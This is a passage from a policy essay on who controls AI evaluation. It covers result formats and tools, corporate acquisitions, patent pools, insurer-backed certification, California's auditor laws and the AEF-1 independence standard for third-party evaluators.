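Batzner and colleagues deliberately accept incomplete records, because a stricter rule would exclude many existing results. This is sensible for an archive but too lenient for a safety standard. A regulator could keep the format and require more of its fields, such as the number of tasks and attempts, the scaffold and the time limit. This would take developers little effort, since their software usually has this information already.

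### Who decides what the format contains

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and about 110 more commented informally. Employees of IBM, Meta, Cisco and Hugging Face helped write the paper, along with many academics. Some comments on the current version are public in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, where one reviewer asks how to record a system that passes questions between several models. Outsiders can't follow JTC 21's work on the European standards nearly as closely.

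The project's core maintainers approve new records and settle disputes. Anyone can propose a major change to the format. The maintainers try to reach consensus on it, and if they can't, the majority decides and they record the dissenting views. A contributor can become a maintainer after several contributions, if the community accepts them. No rule requires a balance of organizations among the maintainers, so a company that assigned three engineers to the project for a year could gain a lot of influence without doing anything improper.

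The rules for choosing fields also favour developers, though less obviously. A field had to appear in at least one existing framework or published result, and most contributors had to consider it necessary and expect that others could report it. The last condition keeps out fields that would always be empty. But if developers consistently refuse to disclose something, such as how many versions of a model they tested before publishing a score, contributors may conclude that nobody will report it and leave it out. The format would then not show that the information was missing.

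Finished records are better protected. Nobody may edit an accepted record, and a correction appears as a new record linked to the old one. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had used outdated software to test its agent, the maintainers would keep the result, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit another. They couldn't quietly remove an embarrassing score to please the developer, though a "disputed" label could still make people ignore a sound result. Batzner and colleagues report that no such dispute had yet arisen, so these rules are untested.

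### Four rights that a licence does not settle together

An open-source licence mainly covers copying, so it does not guarantee protection against capture. Three other rights matter at least as much.

| Right | Inspect | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and change the material | Anyone | Anyone |
| Use the name | Outside the licence | Outside the licence |
| Approve changes to the main version | AISI and people it authorises | Core maintainers |
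| Run the main repository or database | AISI, on GitHub | The coalition, on Hugging Face |

The right to use a name depends on trademark law, and the MIT licence doesn't mention trademarks. An ordinary word such as "Inspect" is harder to protect than an invented one, but the name can be valuable even without a registered trademark. If a government contract requires results "from Inspect", results from an identical program with another name may not count. The right to copy a tool therefore becomes less useful as more laws and contracts refer to the tool by name.

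One group can also approve changes while another runs the main copy. The coalition's maintainers decide which records to accept, but Hugging Face runs the website that stores them. A host could in principle change how prominently results appear, charge for large downloads or close the account without altering the format.

One way to separate these rights is to give them to a foundation. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools, to a new body under the Linux Foundation. The body's founding "platinum" members, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, paid $350,000 each (Willison, 2025, *Agentic AI Foundation*). This arrangement stops any one member from controlling the protocol, but it doesn't protect the public from an interest the members all share. The Linux Foundation's arrangements for PyTorch, a program for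 building models, help somewhat because the board where paying members sit doesn't make the technical decisions on each project. For an evaluation tool, people who don't work for developers should also take part in the technical decisions.

### When a fork is a real threat

If the owner of an open project behaves badly, users can fork it and leave. The number of forks is weak evidence of how likely this is, because GitHub counts any personal copy as a fork, including one made to prepare a small correction. The Ecosyste.ms entry for *Inspect* listed 286 forks at one point. One personal copy of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *inspect_ai* still refers readers to AISI for documentation.

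A viable fork needs programmers to maintain it and users willing to move together. Suppose ten laboratories use the same tool, and each values being able to compare its results with those of any one other laboratory at $50,000 a year. A fork then appears that is worth an extra $300,000 a year to each of them. A laboratory that moves alone loses the ability to compare results with the other nine, worth $450,000 a year, so it stays. If five move together, each loses only $250,000 a year in comparisons, so moving is worthwhile. The other five would then have good reason to follow. A fork is therefore a much greater threat to the tool's owner when a few large users can coordinate than when there are thousands of small ones.

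Converters also make switching easier. If a converter preserved half the value of each comparison, a laboratory in this example would lose only $225,000 by switching alone, so it would switch. Every Eval Ever may therefore make laboratories less dependent on any one testing program, because they can change programs and still publish in the same format. But a converter can't make the scores themselves comparable, as the two results for LLaMA 65B show.

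Dependence on the format is also growing. A proposal from Drupal, which makes software for building websites, would organise its AI tests the way Inspect does and record the results in Every Eval Ever's format. The stated reason is compatibility with systems already built around Inspect, including one at Hugging Face. This is a good reason, but each project that acts on it makes it a little harder to fork the format later.

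### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models. It also stores Every Eval Ever's database, helps to host the coalition and employs some of the people who wrote the format. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that contributors can also send a score to the model's own page on the site. Many more people will see it there than in a database.

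Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Critics replied that Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026). *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia could help improve "model evaluation" on the site. That help might be welcome, but Nvidia publishes its own models and would be improving the site where people compare them with everyone else's. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI".

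This is only a risk so far, because Nvidia does not yet control the site. The companies expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. The US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, Stan (2026) wrote on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

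Huang's promises mostly concern models and hardware, and Nvidia made them in a blog post that it could later revise. If regulators approve the deal, they could make the promises binding and add a condition on evaluation, such as requiring Hugging Face to display results for Nvidia's models under the same rules as everyone else's. Without waiting for regulators, the EvalEval Coalition could keep a complete, regularly updated copy of its records with another host, because they are text files under an open licence. This would protect the records, but the coalition could still lose the audience that the model pages bring.

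### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Promptfoo is an open-source program that companies use to evaluate AI applications and attack them in search of weaknesses. On 9 March, OpenAI, whose models the program tests, announced that it had agreed to buy the company behind it, subject to the usual closing conditions (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported an earlier valuation of $119 million. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo said that 130,000 developers used the program each month, and promised to keep it open source and continue supporting models from many providers.

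OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, and to use it to help customers document their tests for compliance. A bank could then buy an agent from OpenAI, test it with OpenAI's tool and show its regulator a report from OpenAI's platform. This is convenient, and OpenAI has an interest in finding weaknesses before attackers do, but it has less interest in offering a tool that makes a competitor's agent look safer than its own.

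OpenAI's developer documentation now includes a guide to moving tests from its older product, OpenAI Evals, to Promptfoo. The guide directs OpenAI's customers to Promptfoo, so more people will probably come to depend on it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has changed the tests to favour its models.

If OpenAI ever did, it would most likely do so through the defaults, such as which model grades the answers or which attacks run unless the user chooses others. Because the code is public, users could spot such a change and fork the program. Forking is probably easier for Promptfoo's users than for Inspect's, because a company that tests its own application before launch mostly compares its new results with its own earlier ones, so it doesn't need thousands of others to switch with it. The promise to remain open source is therefore useful, but OpenAI could still put its best new features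 only into Frontier, and a fork couldn't copy those.

### Patents and the Shared AI License Foundation

Patents can restrict even software that everyone is free to copy. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents. Some lawyers think it implies permission to use any that belong to whoever released the code, but it can't grant permission for patents that others own. The Rambus dispute showed how much trouble an undisclosed patent can cause once an industry has settled on a design.

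The Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), launched in April 2026, deals with part of this problem by having its members license certain AI patents to one another. The founding board consists of Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Block and Figma joined as ordinary members, and eBay, TD Bank and, later, Canon joined as observers. Membership costs $25,000 a year at every level, though young companies may get discounts, according to Mondaq. The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, but members can't pass it on to others (CMS, *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models*, 2026). OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined when Scherer reported on the launch in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026).

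The SAIL licence covers only patents on foundation models and related technology, so its pool is smaller than the announced totals. The Shared AI License Foundation's announcement referred to more than 33,000 patent families (groups of patents on one invention) that members had acquired and filed since 2019, and Canon's arrival raised the figure above 62,000. Scherer cites estimates that 4.3% of IBM's portfolio, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's would qualify for the licence. If 4% of the original 33,000 families qualified, the pool would have contained about 1,300. IBM and Microsoft together would supply more than 90% of the qualifying patents, and Anthropic 0.3%.

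The licence covers foundation models and the software and services that support them, including for training. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and field-specific versions of models. The accounts by Mondaq, CMS and Scherer don't mention evaluation tools, so whether SAIL covers them depends on how its membership agreement defines the covered technology. A program that a developer uses to test a model during training seems to fit "enabling software" fairly well. A separate product for testing a bank's chatbot, or a test designed only for medical models, could be excluded.

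CMS also points out that no standards body is involved in SAIL, so nobody has to declare which patents a common test would need. An independent evaluator that doesn't join gets no protection from the licence, even if every developer whose models it tests is a member. If it joins, it has to pay the annual fee and license any qualifying patents it owns to those developers.

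## Certification by private firms: AIUC-1 and California's verifier laws

A bank buying an AI agent could ask the seller for a certificate from an outside firm instead of a report from the seller's own testing tool. The certificate is better evidence only if the outside firm would refuse one to a paying customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents, argues that its insurance business gives it a reason to refuse. California took another approach in September 2026, passing two laws that put private auditors under light state supervision.

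### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers an agent's privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*. Cabahu's *axigetik*, which advertises help with certification, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. A control is a specific measure, such as a limit on the customer records an agent can open. The counts may have changed, because AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

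According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then withstand thousands of hostile prompts. Auditors review the company's controls once a year, and the agent is retested at least every quarter. The frequent tests are useful because an agent's behaviour can change overnight when a developer updates its underlying model.

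AIUC owns the text of AIUC-1 and also accredits the auditors, which is unusual. ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, for example, but separate accreditation bodies decide who may certify companies against it. Some of AIUC's auditors are well established, such as the British standards body BSI, which checks companies' policies and procedures for the certificate (BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). But an auditor that thought AIUC-1 had become too lenient would have to complain to the company that controls its accreditation.

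Outsiders have some influence on the text. Sensiba credits the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory with helping to develop the standard, and reports that a consortium of more than 250 security executives backs it. Many of these executives work for companies that buy agents, so they have good reason to want strict tests. But their companies may also sell or deploy agents that need a certificate, and backing the standard does not necessarily give the executives a vote on it.

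No law requires an AIUC-1 certificate, so its value depends on customers. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends it to organisations whose buyers are asking for evidence that they manage AI responsibly. Whether a victim receives money depends on whether the company also has an insurance policy and on what the policy covers, because the certificate itself doesn't pay anyone. Fini's *AIUC-1*, a software vendor's glossary entry, therefore overstates the protection when it says that conformance carries a financial guarantee because insurance backs the standard.

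AIUC could therefore weaken its standard without anyone else's consent, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. It is unclear whether the financial losses would be large enough to deter it.

### Which losses does the insurer bear?

*Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), by AIUC's founders Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, argues that insurers have a reason to find out which precautions work. They have to pay when a dangerous product they insured causes harm, but they lose customers to competitors if they demand pointless precautions. American fire insurers helped to fund Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and car insurers still pay for independent crash tests.

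The argument works well for frequent losses of moderate size. Suppose an AI customer service agent sometimes promises refunds it shouldn't. A new test would cost $20,000 a year and lower the annual chance of a $100,000 claim from 50% to 10%. The insurer would save $40,000 a year on average, so it would want the test in the standard even if it had to pay for it.

Relying on insurers to require tests works much less well for disasters. Suppose another test costs $200,000 a year and lowers the annual chance that an AI agent does $1 billion of damage to other companies from 0.1% to 0.05%. The test reduces expected damage by $500,000 a year. But if the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer saves only $5,000 a year and has no financial reason to require the test. The company that deployed the agent would be liable for the rest of the damage, but it might go bankrupt long before paying it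 all.

| Loss | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|
| A covered claim below the policy's limit | The insurer, after the customer's own share |
| Damage above the limit | The customer, then the victims if it can't pay |
| Harm that the policy excludes | The customer, then the victims if it can't pay |
| Harm that nobody can trace to the agent | The victims |

The last row matters a lot for AI. If an agent leaks personal data and criminals use it a year later, the victims may never learn that the agent was the source. Liability insurance also pays only when the insured company is legally responsible, so the insurer gains from anything that helps its customers win in court. It would profit from a certificate that impressed judges even if the certificate didn't make agents safer.

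Insurers also set new prices, usually every year, so an insurer that expects more accidents can charge more. It might even prefer a large, risky market to a small, safe one if it can predict the losses. It loses money mainly on accidents it failed to anticipate. This gives it an incentive to estimate the danger correctly, which is useful for AI because surprises are common, but not an incentive to reduce the danger.

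How much AIUC itself loses also depends on its contracts. Many specialised underwriting firms design and sell policies for a commission while a larger insurer pays most of the claims, though such a firm may still lose its partner after a bad year. If a company buys only the certificate, AIUC earns the fee without insuring any of the losses. Buyers could judge how strong AIUC's incentive is if it published the share of certified agents it insures, the limits and exclusions of its policies, and how much of each claim it pays.

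A public licensing agency can consider damage above an insurer's policy limit. It can also keep a product off the market, require tests for harms that no one could sue over, and apply the same rule to companies that would never volunteer. But its officials don't bear the losses from their mistakes, and they may depend on the industry for expertise. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its work on certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. An insurer is probably better at noticing a rise in ordinary claims, while an agency with competent staff is better placed to act on rare disasters. Insurers can add their own requirements to a minimum set by the agency.

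### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary state designation for "independent verification organisations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for anyone who audits the controls that state law requires for an AI system. The table summarises the final texts, from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

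| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors? | The Government Operations Agency designates them | The same agency registers them |
| Deadline for the agency | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| May the audited company pay? | Yes, at market rates | Yes, if the payment is reasonable |
| Main ban | Payment that depends on the result | Interests likely to impair independence |
| Must developers hire a verifier? | No | Not under this law |

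A state agency approves verifiers under SB 813, so AI companies don't control which ones are approved. The agency must consider whether an applicant has technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending a verifier that misrepresents its work or lacks independence. AIUC-1's auditors aren't subject to these safeguards.

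SB 813 is less specific about the tests. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it would use, and the agency takes these into account. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. The law has no balance rule to stop the companies from agreeing on tests that are easy for all of them, although the agency makes the final decision, not the working groups.

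Designated verifiers must report annually on their methods and on any changes in their funding that bear on their independence. They may redact trade secrets and security information if they describe what they removed and why. The report doesn't have to include results for any particular developer, so a verifier could pass every model it examined for three years and the public couldn't tell from its reports.

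AB 1405 goes further on conflicts of interest. An auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role in the same subject at the audited company. People working on the audit may not negotiate for a job there, but the law doesn't stop them from accepting one the day after they finish. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient well before any negotiation begins. An older version, according to a CalMatters summary, barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months.

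To register under AB 1405, an auditor supplies its certifications, the standards it uses and a description of its services. It doesn't have to pass an examination, so registration doesn't prove competence. Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The law also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct. This could be one of its most useful parts, since employees are more likely than outsiders to know that a test never took place.

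The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, including a description of anything it couldn't examine, and must keep the supporting documents for ten years. AB 1405 does not require the auditor to publish the report or send it to the state. The agency can obtain information when someone alleges a violation, so it will depend heavily on people reporting suspected violations.

An AIUC-1 audit that a company buys only to reassure its customers would probably fall outside AB 1405, because the law covers audits of controls needed to comply with state law. AIUC-1 could still become part of California's system, because SB 813 directs the agency to consider existing standards, including those of auditors and AI companies, and to accept similar audits that meet its requirements.

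### What a verified developer gets

An audit helps a developer fairly little in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury may consider the audit and still find the developer negligent. The wording applies whether or not the developer did well in the audit, so a victim's lawyer could presumably ask what the auditor found and why the developer ignored it.

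Authorities presume that companies following a European harmonised standard comply with the law. California considered two similar advantages for certified developers but enacted neither. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (McNerney) (2025) analysed a draft that would have given developers civil immunity for harm from certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) later described a weaker protection, a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

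Legislators also reduced the state's role in SB 813. The mid-2026 version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* still described the bill as creating a commission when Newsom signed it, but the final text assigns the work to an existing agency and gives verifiers more choice of methods.

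Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI announced its support hours before the signing, as Gizmodo reports. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane presented OpenAI's support as a way to strengthen safety while the company pressed Congress for mandatory national rules. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) had opposed an earlier version of the auditor bill. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026)).

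Support from developers is not evidence of capture, since they may want credible outside checks. They also give up little by supporting a law that doesn't oblige them to hire anyone. The amendments removed both a benefit that developers would have liked and a state body that might have constrained them, so the changes didn't clearly favour or disadvantage developers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) named Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source in January, but this doesn't show who asked for the later changes.

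The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the agency's deadline, so the first important decisions about verifiers have not yet been made.

### The case for competing private regulators

California's system draws partly on an idea developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of them. The regulators compete on price and the quality of their methods, while the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

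Private regulation lets elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing how to test a frontier model. A private regulator can pay specialists more than a ministry can, and it can replace an outdated test without waiting for new legislation. If one regulator finds a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour, the others have a reason to copy it or find a better one.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes voluntary private oversight in which developers that join get protection from certain lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. California neither requires developers to hire a private regulator, which Hadfield and Clark propose, nor offers this protection from lawsuits. Most demand for verifiers will therefore have to come from customers, insurers or other laws.

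One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose a strict verifier would probably delay a new model by a month, costing the developer $100 million in sales, and a lenient one would approve it immediately. Even a developer that cares about safety will be tempted to decide that the lenient verifier has the more sensible method. The strict verifier then loses customers and either relaxes its test or closes. Critics of credit rating agencies made much the same complaint after the 2008 financial crisis, because banks that issued securities had chosen and paid the agencies that rated them.

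Hadfield and Clark answer that the government can revoke a lenient regulator's licence. Under the 2025 proposal, the regulator's customers would also lose their legal protection, which gives them a reason to avoid reckless regulators. These penalties should help when the government can see that a regulator is failing, but accident statistics won't show this quickly if accidents are rare. If lax testing raised the annual chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%, there would still be about a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years (0.99¹⁰), so the lenient regulator's safety record would probably look as good as a strict one's.

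Withdrawing a regulator's licence would also be hard if three of the five leading developers used it, because the government would have to disrupt most of the industry at once. The regulator would know this. The government needs a way to detect a regulator's bad work early and correct it without closing the regulator.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on whether such a correction can work comes from a study of pollution audits in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to submit annual audits by private firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

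The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, the regulator randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly. Independent technical staff later repeated the measurements at about a fifth of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

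Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't just come from using better firms.

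Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. A standard deviation here measures how much pollution normally varies between plants, so the effect was modest but worthwhile. The reduction depended on a regulator that could punish the worst offenders once it had accurate reports. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment more widely.

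The trial shows that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can affect what they report. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. Assigning auditors at random might have had a much smaller effect on its own, since an auditor that nobody checks can still save money by not visiting the plant.

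### A market with five developers

Central payment is the easiest part to copy in AI. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and the fund could pay verifiers a fixed fee for each model. The fee would have to be generous, because evaluating a frontier model takes a lot of time from scarce specialists. If developers control the body that sets the fund's fees and decides which verifiers are eligible, a verifier that finds too many problems could still lose its income.

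Random assignment would achieve less than in Gujarat because there are so few developers and auditors. If each developer were randomly assigned one of 40 auditors every year, a given auditor would have about a 7% chance of being assigned to a given developer at least once in three years. With only three auditors, the chance would be 70%, so each auditor could expect to meet the same developers again and would have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Excluding auditors with a conflict of interest could leave only one or two. Developers may also offer those auditors consulting work or jobs, and even non-profit evaluators depend on developers for access to models.

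For this reason, repeat checks probably matter more in AI than random assignment. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. The developer would have to keep that version available and give both teams the same access, including to any internal safety records the first team relied on. Unless the law required this, the developer could prevent a repeat check by retiring the model.

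Results from two honest tests of the same model will also differ more than two measurements of the same chimney. If a model fails 10% of 400 prompts, a second test with 400 similar prompts could by chance produce a figure four percentage points higher or lower. The checkers would need to look for patterns over many audits, or compare the individual answers, before accusing an auditor of leniency. Because there are few developers, each auditor produces only a few reports a year, so patterns would take longer to find.

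AIUC could try some of this without a new law. It already accredits the auditors, so it could assign them to customers at random, pay them from a common fund and publish the results of repeat checks. Some customers would object to losing their choice of auditor, and the audits might cost more, but buyers would have much better reason to trust the certificate. AB 1405 allows California's agency to add professional standards on independence, which might be enough for it to require repeat checks. Central payment would probably need new legislation, since both laws expect the audited company to pay.

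None of this would correct a weak standard. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution against a legal limit that neither they nor the plants could change. But if AIUC dropped a difficult test, or California's agency accepted a verifier's easy benchmark, even an honest, randomly chosen auditor would accurately report that the model had passed. Someone without a stake in the certificates would still need to review the tests, ideally by trying them on models with known dangerous behaviour and publishing how often the tests detect it.

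## AEF-1: an independence standard written by evaluators

Verifiers of AI models have so far mostly been small research organisations, and the companies they assess choose them and decide what they may see. A group of these organisations, the AI Evaluator Forum, wrote a standard called AEF-1 that sets out what an evaluator needs before it can call its work independent. AEF-1 therefore applies most directly to the organisations that wrote it. Developers can still undermine it from outside, because an evaluator can't follow a rule about access or time if the developer won't give it enough of either.

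### What AEF-1 asks for

The Forum describes its twelve members as leading research organisations. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, and Transluce, a research non-profit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum. AEF-1, whose full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) quotes or describes most of the conditions below, and NPR reports the condition about time.

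| Subject | Condition or question in AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| Control | The developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator clearly disclosed any that were relevant |
| Ownership | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it |
| Employment | Does anyone on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor? |
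| Time | An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days |

The condition on control prohibits an arrangement, but an evaluator can meet those on ownership and conflicts of interest just by disclosing its conflicts. Requiring only disclosure is reasonable in a small field, and it resembles an earlier academic proposal. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 previous works, recommends that evaluators report who they are, what they examined, what access they had and who reviewed their work.

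SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, made such a disclosure. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days, a fifth of the time that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. Readers of the disclosure know not to put too much weight on a reassuring result, but it didn't get SecureBio any more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

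An evaluator that refuses such terms alone risks losing the developer to a competitor. Evaluators could agree to refuse them together, but competitors who jointly refuse a customer may violate antitrust law.

The Forum's members would also gain from a lenient standard, because they would have less to disclose and fewer staff to exclude. That incentive doesn't show that they weakened the standard.

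### The open letter and Accenture

The Forum has also published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access, to be "meaningfully independent". Banking supervisors similarly place examiners inside large banks. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter with this demand on 18 September 2026. The letter said that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

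The second of these conditions is stricter than anything in the table above, and Anthropic's first embedded evaluator would probably fail it. On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. The two companies had already formed a business group in December 2025 to help other firms adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, Accenture could lose some of this work.

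Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working for both companies makes Accenture less dependent on either, but also gives it an interest in businesses trusting AI generally. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation deal did not address the potential conflict.

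Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This $1 billion, the deal's best-known figure, is not the price of a contract. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, citing their urgency, but thinks pooled or government money should fund them in the long term. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

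One advantage of a large firm like Accenture is that it has many other customers and could survive losing Anthropic, while a start-up that earned most of its income from one developer might not. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's requirements for embedded evaluators, which include having no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. How well Accenture meets the last requirement depends on how much its business with Anthropic is worth.

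### Bak-Coleman's objections to the text

Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in an essay on 28 November 2026. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and on 3 December he published a second essay about its loopholes. In it, he imagines an evaluator who used to work for an AI company and gave his shares to his sister when he left. Their father has invested in the company and pays for the evaluation through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job at the company, and he worries that he would lose both the job and any future invitation if his report were harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

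He is right about employment. The checklist question is whether anyone works for the developer "simultaneously", so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" the day after leaving the company or while considering its job offer. Scientific journals generally look further back. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. California's AB 1405, with its 12-month rule and ban on job negotiations, is also stricter than AEF-1.

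Bak-Coleman also gives real examples. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic and answered "no" to the employment question, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. His source is the assessment's own disclosure section, so METR apparently disclosed the talks without a specific question requiring it to. AEF-1's general condition on conflicts of interest would cover such talks on any natural reading. But Bak-Coleman also found that METR's checklist for an earlier report covering OpenAI didn't mention that one contributor had recently worked there. The general condition evidently doesn't always lead to disclosure, and answering a question about the previous two years would take evaluators very little effort.

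His objection about competitors is also correct, but less serious. AEF-1 forbids control by the developer whose model is being tested but doesn't expressly forbid control by a rival. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's influence would also tend to make a report too harsh, and the developer would have good reason to complain. The Forum already has a better rule in its letter, where it objects to ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, including rivals.

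Personal ties are harder to write rules about. AEF-1 seems to mainly cover shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly, which leaves out siblings, friends and former colleagues. In practice, METR has gone further. It disclosed in one report that some people directly involved had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of these companies' staff. But "some people" could mean a junior programmer or the lead author, so readers would learn much more if the report gave each person's role in the evaluation, even without names.

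Excluding everyone with such ties would be difficult. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Medical guideline committees offer a possible compromise. Under the rules of two American heart associations, which Bak-Coleman cites, a panellist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how a system works but leave the conclusions about OpenAI to others.

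Bak-Coleman objects that a donor can fund an evaluator while holding an undisclosed stake in an AI company. The condition on control doesn't help, because a shareholder isn't the developer. The general condition on conflicts might help, if the evaluator knows about the donor's shares and considers them relevant. AEF-1 could solve this by requiring evaluators to name every donor who provides more than, say, 5% of their budget and to ask those donors to declare their stakes in AI developers. Evaluators would probably lose a little funding, because some donors would rather give anonymously.

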